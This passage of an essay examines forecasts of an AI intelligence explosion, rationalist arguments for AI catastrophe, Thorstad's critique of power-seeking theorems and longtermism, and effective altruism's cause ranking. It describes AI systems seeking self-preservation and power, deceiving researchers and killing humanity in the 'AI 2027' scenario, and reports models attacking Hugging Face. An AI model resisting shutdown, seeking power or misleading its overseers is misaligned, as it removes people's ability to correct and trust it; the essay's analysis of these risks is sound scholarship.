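Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier speed-up to around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of its four measures, however, shows no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 and still active, nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's pace doubled once in 2024 and Anthropic's doubled once in late 2025. Each company seems to have jumped once to a faster but steady pace, whereas an intelligence explosion would require the pace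 to keep rising.

The loss figures also measure the results of the research but not the resources it used. If OpenAI used ten times the computing power to get its result, research may have become harder even as progress sped up. Other evidence suggests that better algorithms account for only part of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that improved its own design would be working on the smaller source of gains, unless it could also make better data.

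Many algorithms also show their full benefit only in very large training runs, so an AI system would need a lot of compute to find out whether its ideas work. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress at large scale every few months. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

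The record of 2026 makes untenable the simplest version of Thorstad's view, in which progress was already petering out, but it does not refute his view as a whole. The loop that Good described has also partly begun. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they still perform unevenly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for such research are also getting harder to measure. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If the backlog explains 2026, the fall in loss should slow again once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is now driving the research, each comparable fall should take less time than the one before. Kaplan's wish to avoid self-improvement without human oversight, and the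 bans that others propose, make sense only if this acceleration is a real possibility.

### The rationalist community

Even with an accurate forecast of a model's loss, researchers would know little about what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Yudkowsky is the central figure of the rationalist community, the movement that has done the most to make people fear the singularity rather than hope for it. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, and at first he wanted to hasten superintelligence. Within a few years he had decided that it would be lethal unless somebody first worked out how to make it friendly.

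Yudkowsky set out his way of thinking in the Sequences, a long series of blog posts written between 2006 and 2009, and started the forum LessWrong in 2009. Most of the posts are about reasoning rather than AI. They describe errors that psychologists have found in human judgement and recommend habits that might correct them. He also wrote a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry Potter approaches magic as a scientist. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a community grew around the forum, with shared houses, a training centre for rational thinking and wealthy donors from the technology industry.

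Rationalists aim to assign each belief a degree of confidence and to update it by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system hides its real aims. A test flags 80% of systems with hidden aims and 20% of honest ones. Out of 100 systems, 10 would have hidden aims, and the test would flag 8 of them along with 18 of the 90 honest ones. A flagged system therefore has an 8 in 26 chance, or about 31%, of hiding its aims. This is about three times the original estimate, but the system is still probably honest.

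The same habit produced estimates of p(doom). In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith built one by giving a probability to each of six steps toward disaster by 2070: 65% that people can build powerful AI agents, 80% that they have strong incentives to do so, 40% that aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, 65% that some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways, 40% that this disempowers humanity, and 95% that this is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 5%.

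Such a calculation shows which steps two people disagree about. Someone who puts the third step at 80% instead of 40%, for example, gets a total of 10%. But the calculation also makes guesses look like measurements, and Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. A long chain of steps can also mislead, because people tend to forget that evidence for one step is often evidence for the next.

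Former members have described parts of the community as cult-like, and many rationalists believe that their community is one of the few groups that could save humanity. That belief could make people reluctant to hear that the danger is small, but it does not show that the argument for the danger is wrong.

### The argument for catastrophe

The argument begins with what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine could in principle have no goal except making paperclips. Rationalists reject the objection that a very intelligent being would abandon such a goal as silly or immoral. They argue that it might well understand morality and still not care about it, just as a con artist understands trust. This seems right, but it establishes only that such a machine is possible, not how likely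 anyone is to build one.

The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever a machine's goals are, it will usually achieve more of them if it stays switched on, has money and computing power, and nobody changes those goals. Because people could switch the machine off, and they use resources that it could use, it could be dangerous to them without being hostile.

The last step is that alignment is unsolved. Nobody knows how to give a machine a chosen goal and verify that the machine has adopted it. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat any attempt to correct it, people have to get its goals right the first time. The intelligence explosion matters most here because engineers usually learn from failures, and they would have no time to do so if a system went from harmless to unstoppable within a few weeks.

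Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. Their main argument compares training with evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people came to want things that had merely been associated with doing so, such as sweet food and sex. Then they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, they argue, training selects an AI system for behaviour that its makers reward, but the system may end up with a goal that resembled the intended one only during training. With enough power, it would pursue that goal in forms that nobody would recognise or like.

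The comparison with evolution is a good reason to expect surprises from AI, but a weaker reason to expect extinction. AI developers can inspect their systems, test them in artificial situations and change their method partway through, none of which was possible in human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these tools work on weak systems but may fail on the first one strong enough to be dangerous. Experiments on today's models cannot settle this point, which helps explain why the two sides make so little progress.

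### Do most goals lead to a bid for power?

The second step has drawn the most careful criticism. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore seek some power, and that many agents would seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control. Only the last is enough for a catastrophe, and it does not follow from the other two. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

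The usual way to close the gap is to argue that AI systems will have badly distorted goals. There are many small examples of this. One program that had to minimise the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad doubts that such failures will become severe enough to cause a catastrophe, because they come from very simple systems, whereas a language model has absorbed a great deal about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

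This is weak evidence. The rationalists never doubted that an advanced AI would know the right answer, and a model may answer a philosopher one way and act differently during a difficult task. OpenAI's models presumably had access to good arguments against hacking when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But an attack on one company is far from an attempt to disempower humanity, so Thorstad's distinction still holds.

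Other researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), defines the power of a state *s* as the average value that an agent could achieve from there:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the value of the best plan starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which does not count toward power. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, the theorem is that states with more options have more power for most reward functions.

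For example, suppose an agent can either be switched off or stay on, and staying on lets it choose between outcomes A and B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and A or B does in the other four, so under most of these reward functions the agent does best by staying on.

Thorstad replies with a trick he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states. Once there, the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never return. If there are eight such states, eight of the ten outcomes are harmless, and going to Dreamland is the agent's best choice under most reward functions. If that is a reason to expect safe behaviour, the danger is easy to fix. One might object that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then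 counting outcomes is not a good guide to what agents will do.

His deeper objection is that training does not give AI systems their goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her, because upbringing did not give that person values at random. I think this is where the theorem fails as an argument for doom.

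### "AI 2027"

The scenario "AI 2027" combines the intelligence explosion and the failure of alignment in one story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, who writes the most widely read rationalist blog. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By March 2027, they write code better than any human, and the company's algorithms improve about four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. By autumn, a later system has raised that to fifty times, or about a year's progress every week.

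Researchers then find signs that this system is misleading them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain continues because it fears a Chinese rival, and around 2030 the AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the company pauses, replaces the system with one whose reasoning people can read, and solves enough of the alignment problem for humanity to survive, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

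The speed-up factors connect this story to the table of doublings, because they assume that AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. The vivid detail makes the mechanism easy to understand, but every added event makes the whole story less probable. The authors said from the start that 2027 was the most likely single year and that their median estimates were later. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point. In spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier again. Rationalists recommend revising a forecast when evidence arrives, but shifts this large within a year show that no particular date deserves much weight.

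### A survey of 111 experts

Field surveyed other researchers to test how far these arguments have reached them. Most people on the mailing list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and members of a safety fellowship. Of the respondents, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% (about ten people) were safety researchers.

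The two clusters of answers, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, closely match the argument for catastrophe. The first is close to the view that AI is a normal technology. The second accepts something like instrumental convergence, often without knowing the term. Of all respondents, 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters also correlate with whether and when people want AGI. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wanted AGI soon gave the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

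The most often quoted result is that 78% of experts think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure comes from Field's abstract, while the text and the table of results give 77%, a difference of about one person. A larger problem is that the statement mentions neither extinction nor a probability, so someone with a p(doom) of 1% could agree with it, as could someone who worries mainly about terrorists using AI.

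The sample is also small and may not be representative, since people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Field reports that in a much larger survey of thousands of authors, roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

The link Field found between scepticism and unfamiliarity with AI safety is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

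## Effective altruism: choosing causes by expected good

Anyone who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously still has to decide whether reducing it is a better use of money than, say, fighting malaria. Effective altruism developed around choices of this kind. Its members first focused on global poverty, and AI is now also one of their top priorities.

### From the pond to the pledge

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the founding argument in his 1971 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". He asks readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin their clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that they should do it. Singer's explanation is that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. This principle applies regardless of distance or how many other people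 could help. So if a donation would save a child abroad, spending the money on new clothes is as wrong as walking past the pond.

Many readers think this principle is too demanding. There is always another child to help, so someone who followed it strictly would have to keep giving until another gift would hurt them about as much as it would help anyone else. The principle also doesn't settle where the money should go.

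In 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill offered a practical answer to both problems by founding Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities, an approach Forlini describes as treating ethics like a math problem. A tenth is a lot to give, but with a fixed minimum, members know when they have done enough. To choose charities, they could use GiveWell, an American organisation that had started evaluating them in 2007. A sister project, 80,000 Hours, applied the same thinking to careers, and in 2012 Ord and MacAskill set up the Centre for Effective Altruism as the parent organisation for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can.

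### What the definition leaves out

*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines effective altruism as both working out how to do the most good with given resources and using the answer to improve the world. As a working assumption, it takes "good" to mean wellbeing and counts everyone's wellbeing equally.

Unlike utilitarianism, this definition of effective altruism includes no claim about what people must do. A member can give a tenth of her income and spend the rest on her family. Effective altruism, as MacAskill understands it, also doesn't permit anyone to violate people's rights to increase the total good. A Christian who regards charity as a duty and theft as a sin could join without giving up either belief.

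The definition makes the movement hard to attack, perhaps too hard, since few people object to finding out how to do good. Critics object to members' conclusions and the methods used to reach them. These resemble utilitarianism more closely than the definition does, because in practice members usually add up wellbeing and choose the option with the larger total.

Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, is one possible answer to the question of how to do the most good, but many effective altruists reject it. Respondents to the movement's 2024 survey were split over whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, though their average answer was neutral.

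### Ranking causes

Effective altruists compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, neglectedness is how little money and work already go into it, and tractability is how much of it extra resources would solve. Together they give an estimate of what one more dollar achieves:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

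Suppose one disease takes a million years of healthy life annually and receives $1 billion in funding, while another takes 100,000 years and receives $10 million. In both cases, each 1% increase in funding would solve 0.1% of the problem. Another $1 million would increase funding for the first disease by 0.1% and save 100 healthy years, or increase funding for the second by 10% and save 1,000. The smaller problem is the better cause because it receives so much less funding.

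The example assumes that both diseases are equally tractable, but a problem may receive little money because experienced people have tried to solve it and given up. The ranking also applies only to the next dollar, because a neglected cause's advantage shrinks as it receives more money. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) defines the task as finding which causes offer the most benefit "given marginal investment".

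### Malaria against catastrophe

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) recommends four programmes and estimates what each spent per life saved between 2022 and 2024. At $5,000 a life, a round figure towards the top of the range, $1 million saves 200 people. To do as much good in expectation, $1 million spent on preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive would have to lower the probability of that catastrophe by 200 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 40 million.

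| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $1 million | Reduction in risk needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 286 | 1 in 28 million |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | 250 | 1 in 32 million |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 222 | 1 in 36 million |
| Mosquito nets | $5,500 | 182 | 1 in 44 million |

The calculation counts only people who are alive now, so a donor who gives future generations no weight at all can still accept it.

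Such tiny probabilities look absurd, partly because $1 million is small compared with the problem. The break-even reduction for $1 billion is 1 in 40,000. If the risk of extinction is 5%, the money has to remove 1/2,000 of that risk, which seems a modest requirement. But if the risk is one in a million, removing all of it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and malaria charities could save as many for $40 million.

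The main difficulty is finding out what the money achieves. Researchers can give bed nets to some villages and not to others and count the deaths, but nobody can run such a trial on human extinction. A grant might also do harm, for example by helping a company build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose a $1 million grant will shift the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, but a donor isn't sure in which direction. If she is 52% confident that it will help, the expected reduction is 1 in 25 million and she should choose the grant. At 51%, it is 1 in 50 million and she should buy nets. Nobody can judge a grant precisely enough to distinguish 51% from 52%. The comparison shows how small a reduction in risk a donor needs to expect in order to prefer AI safety, but it gives her no way to check whether a grant will achieve it.

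### How AI rose

Global health and poverty dominated the movement's early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025). Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* still shows global poverty as the most popular single cause, but when members had to choose one broad area, 41% picked the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Some of this shift came from members changing their minds, since 42% had switched causes after joining, most of them away from global poverty.

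About 70% of effective altruists surveyed in 2024 rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and about the same share said this of global health. AI was the very top priority for 35%, compared with 30% for global health. The most engaged members leaned towards AI, while the less engaged leaned towards poverty. Members who thought the long-term future mattered most also tended to rate AI higher. Many supporters of AI safety care about future people, although the case for it may not depend on that concern.

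Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. One 2026 grant, $160 million to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is nearly as large as the 2024 total.

The movement as a whole has changed less. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that its organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Roughly half went to global health. The share for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, rose from about 20% to 30%, but outside Coefficient Giving it fell from about 20% to 10%. One funder is therefore largely responsible for the shift of money towards AI. The shift has not reduced malaria funding so far. GiveWell's total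 roughly doubled in 2025, and GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving increased its support to $175 million for 2026.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls doubting that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and half expecting AI progress to slow each year. Progress continued, and he changed his mind. The organisation began funding the field in 2015, when the work "felt highly speculative", but the recent growth owes a lot to what AI systems can now do.

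This growth should make AI safety less attractive by the movement's own method. An extra $1 million would have added 0.6% to Coefficient Giving's AI budget in 2024 but adds only 0.1% in 2026, so each dollar should do about a sixth as much good if nothing else has changed. Berger responds that better AI systems have made safety experiments more tractable. The funder also believes that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which would make waiting harmful.

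### The fall of Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when MacAskill introduced him to "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. He became a trader, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and pledged to give away nearly all of his fortune. Scribner calls him the movement's standard bearer. In February 2022 his foundation started the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million within a year to projects on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns.

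FTX collapsed that November. Customers could not withdraw their deposits because billions of dollars had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

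Many critics concluded that Bankman-Fried had simply taken expected value seriously. They could point to an interview in March 2022, in which the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to play repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it to 1.22. But the chance of surviving all ten is 0.51 to the tenth power, about 1 in 840. Someone who maximises expected value will therefore accept almost certain ruin for a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

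Most members concluded that he had betrayed the movement. MacAskill had written years earlier that effective altruism did not license violating people's rights. Others argued that the fraud was a bad bet even when judged by its expected good, since exposure would ruin customers and disgrace every cause he supported. This second argument is much weaker and protects people less well than a firm rule against fraud, because it depends on the odds of getting caught, and a man who thinks he's cleverer than the regulators will put those odds very low.

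It is unclear how much, if at all, effective altruism influenced Sam Bankman-Fried. After FTX collapsed, a journalist asked him whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, and he largely agreed. The more damaging question was why the movement's leaders had trusted him. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that his former colleagues had warned several of them about his conduct years before FTX failed.

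Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers surveyed members about a year after the collapse and found that satisfaction with the community had fallen. Participation in the main survey also dropped. The number of people answering its question about gender fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, though people can skip a survey without leaving the movement. Earning to give, the career path Bankman-Fried had followed, became more popular among respondents, rising from 10.2% to 15%.

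### Institutions, numbers and donors

An older complaint is that effective altruists treat the symptoms of poverty and ignore the institutions that cause it. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2015 that when outside organisations take over services people expect from the state, it may become harder to build a state that works. Effective altruists reply that they fund political and institutional change whenever it looks effective. Coefficient Giving was the first major funder of the American campaign to legalise more housing, and its grantees have pressed companies into improving conditions for farm animals. These examples show that the method can deal with institutions, but they do not answer Acemoglu's worry about what charity does to governments. His point is strongest where a charity replaces a public service and weaker where it supplies a health ministry with bed nets.

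Critics also accuse the movement of false precision. GiveWell (2017) partly agrees, saying its estimates have so many limitations that it also weighs the strength of the evidence and an organisation's record. For AI there is far less evidence to weigh. Effective altruists answer that every donor who picks one cause over another makes a comparison, and that using a number at least lets others see and challenge the assumptions. This is a good defence of calculating a break-even figure, which is only the reduction in risk a donor would have to believe in, but a poor defence of claiming to know the actual reduction.

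The last major objection is that power over the money is concentrated in a few people whom voters cannot remove. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80% of the money in Moore's estimate, and Coefficient Giving's largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A typical Coefficient Giving grant on AI or biosecurity now needs the approval of only one person besides its investigator, and the organisation approved one such grant, for $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation.

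Its defenders can say that all large foundations are unaccountable in this way, that this one explains its reasoning more fully than most, and that it raised more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. Outsiders still struggle to trace the money. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which a contributor to the movement's web forum compiled from public grant records, first concluded that giving had fallen since 2022. He withdrew the claim after readers supplied missing figures, some for grants that the funder did not intend to publish.

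The movement's members are not representative of the people their decisions affect. Respondents to the 2024 survey were 68.8% men and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. About 70% placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right, and about a quarter were vegan. The survey's organisers do not know how well the 2,078 respondents represent the movement, and suspect the survey missed many of its less engaged members.

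People with similar backgrounds may share the same blind spots. This matters more for AI, whose ranking as a cause depends on judgement, than for malaria, where anyone can check an estimate against the trials.

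## Longtermism: the moral weight of future people

The comparison between bed nets and preventing extinction included only the eight billion people alive today. Longtermism adds everyone who might live after them, which changes the result enormously. William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the term "longtermism" around 2017.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) treats the long-term future as one key moral priority, which can exist alongside others. Strong longtermism makes it the main one. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, meaning everything from about a century on. A government that stores nuclear waste safely for 10,000 years but spends most of its budget on hospitals could be longtermist, but would hardly count as strongly longtermist.

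Their thesis covers only the most important decisions, which in their view are how a society or a donor spends money and which career a person chooses. In these decisions, they say, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They also claim that people ought to choose something close to the best option when a great deal is at stake and that option breaks no serious moral rule and requires fairly little sacrifice. Someone can accept this without being a utilitarian.

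### The three premises

MacAskill, who had spent years raising money for bed nets, wrote in 2022 that the thought of helping unknown future people did not move him at first. Three ideas changed his mind: future people matter morally, there could be a lot of them, and people today can affect how their lives go.

The first premise treats distance in time like distance in space. If someone buries broken glass in a park, it is just as bad for a child to step on it in a hundred years as tomorrow. Some economists value later benefits less merely because they are later. At a rate of 1% a year, a life saved in a thousand years counts for about 1/21,000 of a life saved now. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate of this kind would defeat their argument. Most philosophers reject such discounting, but only 38% of the specialist economists in one survey favoured a rate of zero.

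The second premise depends on how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads. If ten billion people live each century for a million years, a typical span for a mammal species, there will be 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) future lives. Settling the solar system could raise this to 10²⁷, and filling the galaxy with conscious software could raise it to 10⁴⁵. Greaves and MacAskill count any descendants whose moral status is comparable to ours, including machines, and use 10²⁴ as their main estimate.

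The third premise is less obvious, because most effects of an action fade. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that last for a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is a dictatorship that uses superintelligent AI to prevent every rebellion. If the world might soon enter such a state, a small change today in the probability of entering it could matter for millions of years.

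MacAskill compares history to molten glass that people can still shape but that may later set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, on the blog Crooked Timber, calls it contentious that society is malleable now and will be rigid later. This is a good objection to plans for shaping the values of future societies, but it has little force against efforts to prevent extinction, which is permanent no matter how malleable society is.

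Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many lives $100 would save in expectation, for three sizes of the future.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

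In the last column, only AI safety does better than bed nets. The estimate in that row assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of this work. A longtermist who doubts that humanity will settle space or create conscious software therefore depends on the least certain row of the table. Thorstad similarly argues that if the argument that AI systems will seek power is weak, poverty and global health become relatively more attractive causes.

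### Safety before speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. He supposes that each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the local supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people. On that assumption, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable period is one billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total, while an extra percentage point of existential risk loses a hundredth, the same as a delay of ten million years. He therefore says that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, and that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed. If only people alive now count, the same reduction is worth a delay of about a year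 and a half.

The ten-million-year figure is based on the assumption that waiting is safe. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at one in ten thousand per century. At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would add about one percentage point of risk and cancel the gain. But the conclusion still holds, because nobody proposes delaying AI for anything like that long.

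In 2013 Bostrom made a similar calculation for a future without space travel or conscious software. If one billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives.

### Thorstad's reply

That multiplication works only if humanity can expect to last the whole billion years once it has survived the present danger. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be no more than about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher.

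Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) works out what follows if the risk stays that high. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity reaches the end of the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the end of the second with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Counting each century only if humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

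*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + ...] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With *r* at 20%, this is only 4*v*. With *r* at 0.1%, it is 999*v*.

Suppose an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk but leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later centuries. The action is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

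The value of removing this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove, but humanity will probably not last as long afterwards, and these two effects cancel exactly. Removing all of this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 5*v* if *r* is 20%, and from 49*v* to 50*v* if *r* is 2%. The gain in both cases is *v*, the value of one century of human life.

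Bostrom's 2013 example assumes a billion lives in each century. If the risk were 20% in every century, surviving this one would be worth five billion lives, and increasing the chance of survival by 10⁻⁸ would save 50 lives instead of a hundred million. The estimate for AI safety shrinks in the same way. With ten billion lives a century, $100 would save 0.05 lives, about twice as many as the same amount spent on bed nets. That would still be a good use of money, but far from enough to justify setting every other cause aside.

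Thorstad then makes assumptions that favour his opponents. With the risk at 20%, an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1*v*. If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the action is worth 0.5*v*, and if it grows with the square of that number, 4.5*v*. Removing a tenth of the risk from every future century is worth only about 0.56*v*.

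Thorstad also applies the point to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. One of their methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, but they had not allowed for the chance that something else would kill the people saved from the pandemic. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% a century and assumes that the money reduces pandemic risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life saved. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

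### If the danger passes

This reply depends on the risk staying high. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. If humanity survives this century, the future is worth 1,000*v*, including the century itself. The chance of surviving is 80%, so the expected value today is 800*v*, and removing all of this century's risk adds 200*v* rather than *v*. The gain now also depends on the size of this century's risk, and would be only 20*v* if that risk were 2%.

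Thorstad calls this possibility the "time of perils". The longer the perils last, the less this possibility strengthens the case for reducing risk now, which he illustrates by calculating the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
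| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and has a 64% chance of surviving, so she should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die, so he would do better to enjoy the time he has.

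Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but Ord attributes nearly all of his one-in-six estimate for this century to human activity, and an engineered virus or a hostile superintelligence could reach Mars. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology may also create new dangers. The argument that matters most to people who worry about AI is that a well-aligned superintelligence could end the time of perils by managing every other risk. Thorstad does not discuss this argument, saying the question is too large for the paper.

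A longtermist can also reply that nobody should be sure the danger will last. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the effective altruists' web forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to call humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one. If it does, the future would be worth a million *v*, and removing this century's 20% risk would add 200,000*v*. Multiplied by the 1% chance, the expected gain is still 2,000*v*.

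This is the best answer to Thorstad, and it restores most of the astronomical value. But it makes the case for strong longtermism depend on a hopeful possibility that nobody can test.

### People who may never exist

Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, says that the case for reducing existential risk depends heavily on a few ethical questions, beginning with whether it is important that people exist in the future at all. The argument about extinction needs the claim that something is lost if future people never exist, which goes further than saying that their lives will matter if they do.

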